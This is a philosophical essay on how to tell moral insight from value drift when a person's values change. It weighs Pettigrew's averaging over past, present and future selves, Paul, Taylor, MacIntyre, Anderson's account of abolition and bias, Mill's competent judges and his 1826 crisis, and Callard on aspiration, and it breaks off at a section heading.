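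In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that an agent who abandons a goal does not thereby reason badly about means and ends. They accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. But once the agent has dropped the goal, it no longer needs the means to it, so it never fails to take the means to a goal it has. If they are right, the earlier self can call the change a loss but can't call it irrational. This is plausible when a goal simply disappears, but less so when a father deliberately takes a pill that will end his concern for his children by morning, because he still has that concern when he swallows the pill.

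### Life goals and life plans

Effective altruists have applied the same reasoning to human lives. They use *life goal* for an objective that someone pursues for its own sake and with an "optimizing mindset", which means that she tries to prevent changes to the objective, pursues it in all areas of her life and looks for better ways of achieving it. She must have adopted this mindset successfully to have a life goal, because people deceive themselves, and some who claim a life goal mainly want to go on believing that they care.

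A *life plan* is an objective that someone pursues without this mindset, usually to meet some need of her own. An academic career, for example, may satisfy both intellectual curiosity and a wish for status. A surgeon may care a great deal about saving lives on her ward yet never ask whether another job, or a donation, would save more. If she retires early to grow vegetables, she can easily see this as the next stage of her development. People who replace a life goal are more likely to say that their past self feels like a stranger. Such replacements do happen, but from the standpoint of the old goal they are always failures of goal preservation.

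That last claim is partly true by definition, since someone who does not care about keeping an objective does not have a life goal in this sense. It explains why giving up a life goal can feel like a betrayal. But suppose a racist has organized his life around keeping his neighbourhood white and gives this up at 50. He has also failed by the standard of his old goal, and few people would want him to see that as a reason to return to it.

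### Why worry about it?

Some effective altruists start from the same premise, that neither self has more authority, and conclude that people shouldn't worry about drift. To them, the fear of drift looks like clinging to what one happens to want now. People who fear it seem to be afraid of learning more and coming to want something else, which would be a good thing. Those who care deeply about altruism will keep choosing it until the world changes enough that they no longer do.

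One person replied that living in the San Francisco Bay Area seemed to be making them care less about extreme inequality. They saw it so often that it no longer made them as angry, and this felt like getting used to it rather than reasoning their way to a new opinion. The answer was that their surroundings had changed but their values probably had not, because the change would not bother them if they had really lost those values. This did not satisfy the person, who asked whether someone who still feels that distant people matter but stops donating to help them values them as much as before. They had also relied on their anger to know what they valued, and as it faded, their values became harder to identify.

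The worry is some evidence that the value survives, but it may fade as the anger did. In ten years this person may walk past a row of tents on the way to work, feel nothing, and not mind feeling nothing. By the proposed test, their values would then have changed, but they would no longer worry about it. The test is therefore reassuring at every stage, because people worry only while they still have the value.

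The advice to let go also doesn't follow from the premise. If no standpoint is privileged, the earlier self is as entitled to defend what she cares about as the later self is to have moved on. Calling her defence "clinging" privileges the later self's standpoint.

### Changes that nobody can assess beforehand

The philosopher L. A. Paul raises the further difficulty that the earlier self may not understand what she is judging. Friedman (2015), in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*, quotes the definitions from Paul's book *Transformative Experience*. An experience transforms someone *epistemically* if it teaches her something she could not have learned without that kind of experience. It transforms her *personally* if it changes her point of view enough to substantially revise her core preferences or how she experiences being herself. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives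 the example of first tasting durian, which teaches people what the fruit is like, and whether they like it, in a way that no description could. On Paul's account, having a child transforms a person in both ways.

Paul opens her book with the choice of whether to become a vampire. A human cannot know beforehand what that life would be like or how it would change her. Vampires might recommend it, but they would be judging by the tastes they have as vampires.

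Paul's argument concerns a common way of making big decisions, in which a person imagines what each outcome would be like for her, decides how much she would value living through it, and weighs that value by how likely the outcome is. Someone who has never had a child can't imagine what having one would be like. Even if she could, she would not know whether to judge the outcome by her present preferences or by the ones she would have as a mother. *Effective altruism and transformative experience* (Sebo and Paul, 2019) raises this second problem for anyone who expects a decision to change her preferences. In a passage that Rushton quotes in *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, Paul says only that someone who has never had a child cannot make an informed, rational decision about having one by this method. She does not conclude that having a child is never rational, and she suggests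 that people might choose for the sake of *revelation*, to find out what the new life is like and who they will become in it.

Several philosophers think Paul exaggerates how little people can know about a transformative experience before having it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reports Elizabeth Harman's argument that someone who has looked after a much younger sibling, or watched a close friend become a parent, has some evidence of what being a parent is like. Amy Kind argues that a person with a good imagination can scale up from babysitting to imagine being a parent. Paul has replied to Harman that the people in her examples may already have had the transformative experience. This reply protects Paul's definition of transformative experience, but it also means becoming a parent transforms fewer people than it first seemed.

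For changes of values, however, better foresight would help only so much. A man may know from fifty friends that fathers come to put their own children far ahead of everyone else's. He may even imagine vividly how it feels. He still has to decide whether they have discovered something or merely become attached, and his friends' testimony can't tell him, since they all give it from the far side of the change. (Agnes Callard's reply to Paul, that people can work their way towards a value they don't yet fully grasp, assumes that there is something there to grasp.)

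### Averaging over one's selves

Richard Pettigrew had struggled for over a decade to decide whether to adopt a child. He expected that becoming a parent might change his values, and he didn't know which values to consult. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes that a person should think of herself as a group of selves with different values, and decide on behalf of the group. She scores each outcome by a weighted average of how her past, present and future selves value it:

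U(outcome) = α₁U₁(outcome) + α₂U₂(outcome) + … + αₙUₙ(outcome)

Each U is the score one self gives the outcome, and each α is that self's weight. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. If she isn't sure what will happen, she multiplies each outcome's score by the probability she now assigns it, given the option she is considering. She adds up the results and takes the option with the highest total.

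Suppose a student is deciding whether to make a lifelong giving pledge that he could not later escape. His present self scores keeping the pledge at 10 and dropping it at 2. He expects that his future self will score keeping it at 3 and dropping it at 8. Leaving out any past selves, let the present self have weight *w*, so that the future self has weight 1 − *w*. Then:

U(keep) = 10*w* + 3(1 − *w*) = 3 + 7*w*

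U(drop) = 2*w* + 8(1 − *w*) = 8 − 6*w*

Keeping the pledge scores higher than dropping it if 3 + 7*w* is greater than 8 − 6*w*, which means *w* must be greater than 5/13, or about 0.38. With equal weights, keeping it scores 6.5 and dropping it scores 5. If the present self had a weight of a quarter, keeping it would score 4.75 and dropping it would score 6.5.

This is an attractive way to take both selves seriously, but it assumes that a point on the student's scale now is worth the same as a point on his scale later. If the future self's scores were 6 and 16 instead, because he felt everything twice as strongly, the threshold would rise to 5/9, and with equal weights dropping would score higher. Some philosophers deny that anyone can compare scales across selves. Pettigrew thinks it is possible and discusses several methods. He also concedes that the result can depend on how finely the chooser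 divides up the outcomes, and proposes describing them in enough detail to cover everything that any of her selves ever cares about.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), a short version of the argument, Pettigrew explains where the weights come from. He treats the present self as the group's temporary decision-maker, who will soon hand over to a successor. The present self owes something to future selves because they will live with the decision, and may owe something to past selves who made sacrifices for her. He admits that this does not fix the exact weights.

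Giving a person's past, present and future selves equal weight, the obvious choice if no standpoint is privileged, makes it too easy to justify abandoning one's values. Pettigrew's example is Aneri, who can become a conservation officer or a police officer. She doesn't much like the conformity that police work requires, but has read that people who train for the police come to value it. Suppose she has always scored police work at 2 and conservation at 6, and that becoming a police officer would raise her score for police work to 18 and leave conservation at 6. Police work then has the higher weighted average if her future self has a weight above 1/4. With equal weights for one past, one present and one future self, that weight is 1/3. Equal weighting therefore implies that she should join the police, mainly because she would come to like the work. By the same reasoning, someone in an oppressive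 society might do better to learn to approve of the oppression than to reduce it, which Pettigrew finds intolerable.

He therefore gives more weight to the present self, and to other selves the closer their values are to the present self's. His example is Fernando, who can irrevocably commit 10 percent of his future pension to effective charities. Fernando wants to do it now, but knows that when he retires he will want his children to have the money. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should commit the money, because his retired self's values are far from his present ones and so count for less. The more strongly his retired self wants the money back, the further that self's values are from his present ones and the less weight they get. Pettigrew supports this with Derek Parfit's example of the Russian nobleman, a young socialist who fears that age will make him bourgeois.

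This rule gives the right verdicts on Aneri and Fernando, but it does so by favouring the standpoint of whoever is choosing. If the student gives 0.7 of the weight to his present self, keeping the pledge wins by 7.9 to 3.8. If the pledge turns out to be revocable twenty years later, and his older self then gets 0.7 of the weight, dropping it wins by 6.2 to 5.1. Pettigrew accepts that preferences can switch as the weights change, and denies that this makes anyone irrational. Worse, the rule discounts a later self simply for being different. Under the rule, a young bigot who foresees that he will come to respect the people he now despises should give that wiser self little weight, and should give it less the more he expects to improve.

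### Persuasion and a blow to the head

Two men who have been vegetarians for thirty years go back to eating meat. One does so after losing a year-long argument about it with a friend. The other fell off a ladder and woke up in hospital with his memory intact but no concern for animals. Each man's earlier self would have deplored the result, and his later self is content with it. If "insight" and "drift" are only the names that the two selves give to a change, the change caused by the argument seems no better justified than the one caused by the fall. Pettigrew's average also treats the two men alike if their scores and memories match, because it does not depend on what caused a change.

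A defender of the view can reply that people have opinions about how their values should change, as well as about what they should value. The first man entered the argument willingly and thought it a good way to settle the matter. His earlier self disliked the values he ended up with but accepted the way he came to hold them. The second man's earlier self would have done a good deal to avoid the fall. So the defender can use the men's own opinions to tell the two cases apart, without appealing to a privileged standpoint.

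This is a good answer, but some changes also affect what a person regards as a good route. Suppose a woman joins a sect that teaches that doubt is a temptation and that fasting leads to the truth. Before she joined, she trusted argument and would have called weeks of fasting a form of manipulation. Now she trusts the fasting and thinks that argument had kept her blind. Her earlier and later selves disagree about the route as well, and the defender can only report the disagreement. If fasting seems a bad way to find out what matters, whatever she now thinks of it, then we are judging it by something other than her two standpoints.

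Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses a similar problem about governments that "nudge" people, or steer their choices without forcing them. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if it makes people better off as judged by themselves. But some nudges lead to experiences that change people's values, so people may approve of a nudge only because it changed them. Pettigrew suggests that one might give zero weight to any self whose values are impermissible, such as one who has come to approve of oppression. That would exclude some of the worst results, but it raises the same kind of difficulty, because someone has to decide which values are impermissible and can't do so by averaging the selves.

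### Values that allow for their own revision

Unlike the chess robot, people usually have views about what would be a good reason to change their values. A judge who cares about justice also wants to be right about justice, and expects that she is wrong about parts of it. If a colleague convinces her that a punishment she has favoured is cruel, her earlier self need not regard this as a loss, because she would have thought it worse to remain unmoved by a good argument. Omohundro's argument then gives her no reason to resist the change, since the future in which she changes her mind looks better by her present values.

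People who write about goals in the abstract allow for this. Tomasik makes an exception for approved changes, and Bostrom mentions agents that have final goals about their own goals. The effective altruists who write about life goals also allow a person to specify her goal indirectly, for example as acting on whatever she would conclude after long thought in good conditions. Someone with that goal can give up nearly every particular opinion she holds without failing at it. So even if replacing a life goal is always a failure by the old goal's standard, a change of values may not be one, because it need not replace the goal.

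Defenders of the view can answer that standards for revision belong to a standpoint too. One person will listen only to arguments, another also trusts experience, and a third trusts only scripture. Each will call a change insight if it came by the route she accepts, so they now disagree about standards instead. That is true, but once a person has such standards, whether a particular change met them is a matter of fact, and her later self can be mistaken about it. The judge may say that her colleague's argument convinced her when in fact she had grown tired of disagreeing with him. If she still thinks that only arguments should move her, she has misdescribed her own history by a standard she has held throughout. So for people whose standards survive the change, probably most people, "insight" and "drift" can't just be two names for the same event.

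A deeper disagreement concerns what values are. Pettigrew averages the values of a person's different selves, but not their beliefs about the facts. For the facts, she relies on her present beliefs, informed by what she knows of her other selves' beliefs. He argues that no member of a group could complain about this, since they all want their beliefs to be true. At least if values are subjective, the members have no such common aim for their values, and each self could complain if another's values decided for all of them. Someone who thinks that people can be right or wrong about what matters will reject this contrast. She will treat the soldier and the pacifist like two people who have changed their minds in opposite directions about the age of the earth, and ask which of them had better grounds.

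The simple form of the view does not distinguish between the Ana who read her way to partiality and the Ana who drifted there among her colleagues. At 22 she would have called either change a loss, and at 34 she calls it learning. This explains why an old friend and a new colleague can know the same facts about her and describe them differently. But Ana at 22 had reached her pledge by an argument about distance, and if she thought that arguments should decide such things, she would have accepted a missing step as a reason to change her mind, but not a colleague's kitchen. If she still thinks so at 34, both selves can agree that reading was a good way to change and drifting was not, even if they disagree about the tenth. They would find it harder to agree about motherhood, because at 22 Ana may have had no opinion about whether loving a daughter could teach her what she owes to strangers.

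## The view that insight corrects an error about what matters

Moral realists hold that some things matter, and some acts are wrong, whatever anyone thinks. On this view, slavery was wrong in 1700 and would have been wrong even if nobody had ever objected to it. They think there is also a right answer to what Ana owes strangers, and that she may have been closer to it at 22 than at 34, or the other way round. A change of values is insight if it brings a person closer to the truth about what matters, and does so because she understands it better.

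The second condition excludes improvements that happen by luck. If a blow to the head ends a man's contempt for foreigners, a realist can say that his values have improved, but he hasn't learned anything.

Realism fits the way people talk about their worst errors. A man who gives up racism at 50 usually says that he was wrong, not just that his aims have changed, and he thinks he would have been just as wrong if he had died at 49. It would be hard to see what he meant if his later self had no more authority than his earlier one.

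Realism doesn't give anyone a way to tell whether their earlier or later view is right. A woman might think at 20 that a just state may execute murderers and at 45 that it may not, and believe at both ages that she sees the matter as it is. Geologists who disagree about the age of a rock can date it by methods that don't depend on what they already think its age is, but she has no such method for the justice of a punishment. Realists can reply that a question may have an answer even if we have no method for finding it. That is true, but it doesn't help her decide which of her views is correct. For the idea of insight to be useful to her, she needs some way of recognising a correction without an independent test.

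### Arguments about the step itself

The philosopher Charles Taylor, in *Explanation and Practical Reason* (1989), thinks people give up on moral argument too early because they expect the wrong kind of proof. His students ask for "criteria", considerations that both sides must accept and that suffice to show which side is right. In a deep moral dispute there may be none. Yet we rarely meet anyone who clear-headedly rejects a basic moral principle. Even the Nazis, Taylor points out, did not defend murder as such, but claimed that their victims were not really human, or had committed terrible crimes, or were a mortal danger. Such claims can be refuted. So we can start from something the other person already accepts, or could not reject if he saw it clearly, and show him where it leads.

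Taylor adds that we can sometimes judge the step from one outlook to another by how well each explains the other, without first scoring each separately, as we do when we compare two football teams by their goals. He calls arguments of this kind transition arguments and takes an example from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. Physicists in Aristotle's tradition thought that nothing moves unless something is moving it, so they looked in vain for whatever kept pushing a cannonball after it left the cannon. Later physicists, who had the idea of inertia, thought that continued motion needs no explanation. They could account for the cannonball and also for why their predecessors had got stuck. Someone who moves from the old theory to the new one can describe the step as a gain in understanding, and nobody can make an equally good case for the reverse step.

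Sometimes defenders of the old outlook see no problem with it but can't explain the success of the new one. Scholars before Galileo wanted to understand the order of the universe and people's place in it, and had little interest in controlling nature. They also assumed that practical tinkering would never achieve much. When it did, they had no good explanation, although they had never sought that kind of success.

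Taylor sees something similar in changing attitudes to pain. In the middle of the eighteenth century, people in France could watch an executioner torture a man to death in public. They too thought pain was bad, but they also believed that a terrible crime disturbed an order that only a terrible punishment could restore, and that restoring it mattered more than the pain. People who stop believing in such an order lose that reason for discounting the pain. Taylor allows that modern humanitarianism has other causes. The example is also easier than most, because the belief that gave way was largely about how the universe is arranged, and many people change their values without making any such discovery.

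Taylor's boldest suggestion is that a person can sometimes recognise that a step removes an error before she has judged where it leads. Joe isn't sure whether he loves Anne, because he resents her and has vaguely assumed that nobody can do both. Once he sees that love and resentment are compatible, he is sure that he loves her. He trusts his new view of himself because he knows that he reached it by clearing up a confusion. Pete, an eldest son, screams at his parents and bullies his younger siblings because he obscurely feels that the eldest deserves more. When he puts this belief into words, he finds that he doesn't accept it, and his view of what people in a family owe each other changes.

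Besides confusions, Taylor mentions contradictions and relevant considerations that a person has ignored. A landlord may believe that everyone's word should count equally and yet never believe a tenant. A farmer may never have asked himself whether his hens suffer. If either man notices this and changes, he seems to have learned something without needing an outside authority to tell him.

But people can also be wrong about whether they have removed an error. Pete now accepts the description of his feelings that his parents gave to a social worker. Perhaps they were right. But if he had been doing most of the childcare, perhaps he really was owed more than he got, and his family has worn him down. He could feel that he had cleared up a confusion in either case. The woman who joined a sect and came to trust fasting more than argument would also say that she used to be confused. It is often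 easy to check that two beliefs contradict each other, but that does not show which one to give up. The landlord, for example, could remove his contradiction by deciding that tenants' words count for less.

A consideration that someone had ignored is easier to assess. We can ask whether she had overlooked it, whether it is relevant by standards she already held, and whether she still remembers what she used to weigh against it. A farmer who starts to consider his hens' welfare, for example, can still remember that his family depends on the eggs. If someone's new considerations have simply replaced the old ones, we have less reason to think that she now sees more of what matters.

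Taylor claims only that a step can make someone's view "less false". A later step may improve on it again, and he admits that reason may be unable to settle some disputes between very different cultures. A relativist could accept most of this, since Taylor always argues from something that the person already accepts or can't lucidly deny, and someone from another culture may not share that starting point. The lack of a shared starting point is a serious problem for proving that one moral outlook is true for everybody, but a smaller one for a single person looking back, because her earlier and later selves usually share a good deal.

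### Explaining the old mistake

Someone who has really corrected an error should be able to say how she came to make it. *Epistemological crises, dramatic narrative, and the philosophy of science* (MacIntyre, 2012; first published in 1977) begins with people whose understanding of their own lives suddenly breaks down. A man believes his employers value him highly, and then they fire him. He still remembers the friendly lunches and the praise, but he no longer knows what they meant.

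*More about MacIntyre* (Corfield, 2006) quotes the essay's account of how such a crisis ends. The person finds a new story that explains both how he could sensibly have held his old beliefs and how they could have misled him so badly. If the man learns that the firm was failing and that his manager hid this out of kindness, he can make sense of both the lunches and the dismissal. Deciding that his employers were all liars would not explain why he had good reason to trust them.

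The same requirement can apply to values. A lawyer who has worked eighty hours a week for twenty years decides that success matters much less than he thought. Saying "I was a fool" explains nothing. A better explanation would be that his father noticed him only when he won something, that he came to treat winning as proof of his worth, and that this is why each promotion pleased him for only about a week. His new view then explains the short-lived pleasure, which had puzzled him even while he still believed in success.

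In later work on whole traditions of thought, MacIntyre holds that a new scheme must explain why the old one failed, and must also solve the problem that defeated the old one and keep some continuity with it. *MacIntyre Narrative Rationality and Faith* (2001) applies this to religion and concludes that converting from one tradition to another can be a move towards greater intelligibility rather than an irrational leap.

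But people can easily invent explanations of their past errors. A sect may teach its recruits that their old doubts came from pride, which gives them an explanation of why they were so mistaken and why intelligent outsiders still are. The lawyer's story is better because he can check it. He can ask his sister whether their father behaved that way, and he can look for complaints about the promotions in letters he wrote at the time. The recruit's story can be used to explain any doubt, including a well-founded one.

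A good story about how someone came to be wrong doesn't settle whether their change was an insight either, if an equally good story supports the opposite change. The soldier who becomes a pacifist may say that his training had taught him to ignore what weapons do. The pacifist who enlists may say that he could hold his principles only because other people were protecting him. Both stories explain how an honest man could have gone wrong, and a reader with no view about war may find them equally convincing.

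MacIntyre doesn't claim that passing his test proves an outlook true. He contrasts Hamlet with the heroine of Jane Austen's *Emma*. Emma discovers that she has badly misjudged her friend Harriet's social position and adopts Mr Knightley's view, and nothing in the novel suggests that she may have to revise that view too. Hamlet doubts both his beliefs about what happened and his standards for judging it. MacIntyre thinks that philosophers have mostly behaved like Emma when they should have behaved like Hamlet, since the most anyone can claim is to have the best account so far. A realist can add that a series of accounts, each of which explains the failures of the one before, is our best evidence of getting nearer to the truth, but that claim about truth goes beyond MacIntyre's.

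### What abolition suggests about bias

Another approach is to examine how people reached a conclusion, especially whether they tried to correct for their likely biases. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson defends this approach in the Prindle Institute's *Learning from History with Elizabeth Anderson*, an interview about the abolition of slavery. Medical researchers hope that their drugs will work, so they run trials in which neither they nor the patients know who received the drug. People with power have a similar reason to distrust their moral conclusions, because they tend to find rules that favour them acceptable. According to Anderson, thinking harder in private does little to correct this.

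Her example is Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French philosopher who opposed slavery and defended immediate equal rights for women. He agreed that slavery grievously violated the rights of slaves, but he worried that sudden freedom would ruin the economy and the slaveholders, so he proposed a process that would have kept most slaves in slavery for decades. Anderson thinks only bias explains why he was so much more patient about ending slavery than about giving women equal rights.

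Slaveholders who argued with abolitionists could accept the Golden Rule and dispute how it applied. Many claimed that slaves were happier than free workers in the North, whom employers dismissed whenever trade was bad. But slaves kept escaping to the North, and no stream of free workers came south to be enslaved. Anderson counts every escape, and even every deliberately broken tool, as evidence that slaves did not accept the rules imposed on them. Their testimony, along with petitions and boycotts of sugar, made it harder for powerful people to keep assuming that everyone found slavery tolerable.

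Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, treats the labour systems that followed slavery in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States as experiments in living, in which people test moral principles by living under them. By contesting the terms of their work, former slaves helped shape what people understood by freedom. Anderson thinks such experiments are more likely to correct bias when everyone affected can help design them and interpret the results.

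On her account, conclusions reached in this way deserve more confidence but are not necessarily true. She takes moral inquiry to be about which principles people could all agree to live by, and she does not rely on moral realism. Realists can still use her test, just as people who disagree about what health is can use the same blind trial.

To apply this test to her own change of values, a person asks what she would have liked to believe and whether she did anything to counteract that wish. An executive who decides after a promotion that large differences in pay are fair has reached a conclusion that suits him. It would deserve more trust if he then asked the people who clean his office what they thought and looked for the best arguments against his view. Anderson's lecture also discusses William Henry Brisbane, a slaveholder who was shaken by an argument because he could not refute it. He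 later bought back slaves he had sold in order to free them. Comfort can hardly explain a change that cost him so much, though a costly change may come from another bias, such as a wish for admiration.

Other people usually play a part when someone changes their mind. John Newton, a devout Christian, captained slave ships without moral scruples. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, he looked back on this with horror only later in life, when the abolitionist movement had begun to seriously challenge the trade. He must have known what happened on the ships, so his new values did not come from learning those facts. It seems more likely that others got him to take seriously what he had already seen.

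Newton's history bears on a disagreement about how moral progress happens. Justice Everywhere's *Moral progress in beliefs and practices* reports that the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams thinks people first reach a deeper grasp of moral concepts they already have and then put it into practice. The article questions whether progress always follows that order. Some Protestants had rejected slavery long before there was a movement against it, as Gresham College's *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong* points out, so the concepts were available early. But Newton seems to have reached this deeper understanding only after other people had begun campaigning.

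Anderson's test also relies on moral assumptions. Slaveholders could have said that runaway slaves were biased too, by their wish to avoid work. We rightly dismiss this, partly because we think people who bear the burden of a rule should have a say in it, which is itself a moral view. Fuerstein (2025), in *Moral Progress as Liberal Hegemony*, makes a similar objection to the philosopher Rahel Jaeggi, who defines progress by the process that leads to it. He argues that her account can't distinguish progress from other changes unless it favours liberal values from the start.

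Abolition is also a single episode, and it depended partly on luck. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, traces the rise of the British campaign in the late 1780s to circumstances that the American Revolution created. Some of those whose interests are at stake, such as hens, cannot protest as slaves did, yet people have improved some laws on animal welfare. So a change may be insight without having passed Anderson's test. The test seems most useful for beliefs that allow a person to keep something other people say she owes them.

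### Mill's competent judges

The people best placed to compare two ways of life may be those who have tried both. John Stuart Mill makes this proposal about pleasures in *Utilitarianism* (1861). He holds that one pleasure is more desirable than another if all or almost all the people who have experienced both decidedly prefer it, and not because they feel morally obliged to. A contented fool may see nothing to envy in Socrates, but only Socrates knows both sides of the question. When people who have experienced both disagree, Mill goes by the majority.

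But the people who have tried both include former idealists. A woman who spent her twenties campaigning and her forties enjoying a large garden knows both lives, and she may say the garden is better. Mill concedes that many people begin with enthusiasm for everything noble and later sink into "indolence and selfishness", but he doesn't believe they choose the lower pleasures over the higher ones. He thinks they have already become incapable of the higher pleasures before they devote themselves to the lower. He compares the capacity for noble feelings to a tender plant, which dies if a person's work and company give it nothing to live on. People whose capacity has died take the pleasures that are left. Mill treats this separately from temptation, in which someone takes the nearer good while still knowing it is worth less.

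If the only evidence that the gardener has lost her capacity is that she prefers the garden, Mill's reply just protects his thesis, because anyone who disagrees with him no longer counts as a competent judge. The gardener could also make the same argument about the campaigners who pity her. Perhaps they have felt guilty about leisure since childhood and have never been able to enjoy an idle afternoon.

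The reply can be checked, however, if there are other signs of a lost capacity. On Mill's account, the gardener should have become insensitive before she came to prefer the garden. She should find it hard to be moved by the reports that once kept her awake, or to explain what she saw in the work. The feeling might also come back if she had more time and different company. But if a report of a famine still upsets her, and she can describe exactly what was good about campaigning, yet she calmly prefers the garden, then Mill is wrong about her. He offers no evidence about how many former idealists are like this, only his belief. If a defender answered that her feelings must still fall short in some way nobody can detect, there would be no point in asking her.

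A judge who knows both sides may also reach two verdicts. Corfield reports MacIntyre's example of someone in Ireland in 1700 who is at home among both the native Irish and the English settlers. The Irish call one place Doire Colmcille, the oak grove of St Columba, while the English call it Londonderry, a name no one can use without accepting that the settlement was legitimate. The English see settlers acquiring land that belonged to nobody, and the Irish see them seizing land that nobody could ever make private. This person understands both communities perfectly well but has no neutral position from which to choose between them.

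In any case, Taylor thinks Mill can't use preferences to show what is worth wanting. He distinguishes goals we merely have, such as an ice cream after lunch, from goals we think we ought to have. Nobody becomes a worse person by going off ice cream, but someone who stopped caring about cruelty would have become insensitive. Even a universal preference shows only that people want something, not that they ought to want it, just as a smoker's addiction doesn't show that he ought to smoke. This seems right, and it applies to Mill's own wording. When he says people "sink" into selfishness, he already assumes they have lost something they should have kept, and he would hardly withdraw the word if most of them turned out to be competent and content.

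### Mill's breakdown of 1826

Mill had lost this kind of feeling himself, although he never became content with the loss. His father, James Mill, had educated him at home to carry on the work of the reformer Jeremy Bentham, who judged laws and conduct by how much happiness they produced. In the autumn of 1826, when he was 20, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he hoped for came about at that moment. As he tells it in his *Autobiography*, he knew at once that he would not.

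He went on working mechanically through the winter, but took no pleasure in his work or his favourite books. Yet he says he never gave up the conviction that happiness is the test of conduct and the end of life. In the terms used for Ana, his was a case of fading motivation.

Mill blamed the theory of psychology his father had used to raise him. His teachers had supposed that a child learns to desire the general good if praise and blame, reward and punishment lead him to associate it with pleasure. Mill came to think that these associations were too artificial to last, especially in someone trained to analyse everything. Analysis separates ideas that only habit has joined, and he had become very good at it. So he still believed the same things were worth doing, but no longer felt the pleasure that was supposed to motivate him.

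His recovery began when he read the memoirs of the French writer Marmontel. He wept at a scene in which Marmontel, still a boy, loses his father and promises to be everything to the family, and he was relieved that he could still feel. Two years later, Wordsworth's poems helped him further. He concluded that people find happiness by aiming at something else, and that they need to cultivate their feelings as well as their power of analysis.

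Anderson, in *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living* (1991), reads this as a test of Bentham's view of the good life. Mill had lived by that view as faithfully as anyone could, and by its own standard his life should have satisfied him. It didn't, and Bentham's view could explain neither his dissatisfaction nor why poetry helped. Mill's later view, which gave the feelings a larger place and distinguished higher pleasures from lower ones, could explain both. If Anderson is right, Mill learned something about what is good for people by living according to a mistaken theory. His new outlook would also meet MacIntyre's requirement.

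Others have thought he was simply ill. Alexander Bain, Mill's friend and biographer, attributed the crisis largely to overwork. Mill had recently edited Bentham's enormous manuscripts on legal evidence while working at the East India Company. In 1945 A. W. Levi offered a psychoanalytic explanation, in which Mill was suffering from repressed hostility to his father and therefore felt relief when reading about the death of Marmontel's father. On either account, Mill's loss of feeling had little to do with whether Bentham's psychology was true.

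Some of what Mill reports fits a depression well. He lost pleasure in almost everything, including books he had loved for their own sake, and he relapsed several times after he began to recover, sometimes for months. If a false theory had caused the trouble, one might expect a better theory to protect him more reliably. Anderson's reading can allow for some of this, since a way of life that makes a person ill may be a bad one. But Mill is a single case, and his father, who held much the same views and worked very hard, had no similar crisis that we know of. The breakdown is therefore weak evidence against Bentham, although Mill's ideas about feeling may be right on other grounds, such as what other people find when they live by them.

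On each of these readings, Mill's loss of feeling was no evidence against his aims. If he had concluded that winter that reform did not matter, he would have treated a fact about his own state as a fact about the value of reform. His case partly supports his later claim about former idealists, because it shows that a person can lose the capacity for such feelings without choosing to. It does not support the rest of the claim, that their contentment with other pleasures results from such a loss, because Mill himself was miserable.

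### Reasons that a person does not yet grasp

The changes considered so far are mostly ones that people look back on, but a person can also set out to acquire a value. Her problem then is that she doesn't yet see what is good about it. L. A. Paul argues from such cases that we can't assess a transformative experience beforehand. Agnes Callard argues in *Aspiration* (2018) that we can rationally work towards a value for reasons we only partly understand.

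One of Callard's examples is a student who takes a class in classical music because she wants to learn to appreciate it. The symphonies still bore her, and she may have to promise herself chocolate for staying awake. She would be missing the point if she listened only for the chocolate or the grade. But she can't yet listen for a music lover's reason, because she doesn't hear what a music lover hears. Callard calls the student's reason *proleptic*, meaning that it anticipates a better one. The student knows that she grasps the music's value poorly, and she counts on seeing why the effort made sense once she can appreciate that value.

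People can also acquire new values step by step by being corrupted. A young building inspector accepts a coffee from a contractor, then lunch, then tickets to a match. After a few years he overlooks a missing fire door, and his old scruples seem childish to him. Unlike the student, he acted at every step for reasons he already understood, such as free food and not wanting to seem rude. He wasn't trying to see anything he had missed, even if he later describes the change as learning how the world works.

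This distinguishes aspiration from most drift, but not from every kind of corruption. A recruit to a violent gang may sincerely believe that the older members understand something about honour that he is too soft to see. He forces himself to watch beatings and eventually comes to admire what used to sicken him. His reasoning has much the same form as the student's. A realist will say that the student was learning to appreciate something good and the recruit was not. That is surely right, but only someone who already knows that cruelty isn't honourable can use it to tell the two cases apart.

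The student and the recruit may also differ in other ways. The student can find out that she was wrong about classical music. If she listens properly for two years and is still bored, she can say so and take up something else, and a sensible teacher will accept that. If the recruit is still sickened after two years, the gang will say that this shows how weak he is. The student can also keep her taste for the songs she liked before, while the recruit must lose his sympathy for the victims to succeed. Some good changes do require people to unlearn an old reaction, such as a disgust at foreigners that they were raised to feel. But when a person can acquire a value only by becoming unable to notice what counts against it, we have less reason to trust what she says about it afterwards.

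For a realist, either Ana can have gained insight by becoming partial only if partiality is true. Even then, only the Ana who argued her way to it learned anything. Her change looks like a correction by Taylor's and MacIntyre's standards, because she can say what she had overlooked and why. But her conclusion could save her up to 5,400 a year, and the people who would lose that money had no part in her reasoning. If she asked parents in the places she used to fund, they might well agree that a mother may put her own child first, but still deny that this reduces what she owes to others to a hundredth of her income. The exhausted Ana is in something like Mill's position in the winter of 1826 and has no reason yet to doubt her old value. The Ana who drifted into partiality may have the best claim to know both ways of living, but if she can no longer feel what once made her convert the price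 of a kitchen into malaria nets, Mill would not accept her as a judge between them.

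## The view that insight is what a better-informed self would endorse

A person can think she used to be wrong without believing in moral facts that would hold even if nobody cared about them. Suppose a retired teacher who doesn't believe in such facts caned boys for twenty years and is now ashamed of it. She thinks that if she had understood at 30 what a caning was like for a frightened child, and had thought about it for long enough, she would have stopped. So she was wrong by her own standard, though she couldn't see it at the time.

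Moral anti-realists deny that there are truths about value independent of us, but many of them explain moral mistakes as the teacher does. They say she can be right or wrong about her *idealized values*, which are what she would value if she were better informed and had reflected suitably. On this view, a change in her values is insight if it brings them closer to her idealized values.

### The self as adviser

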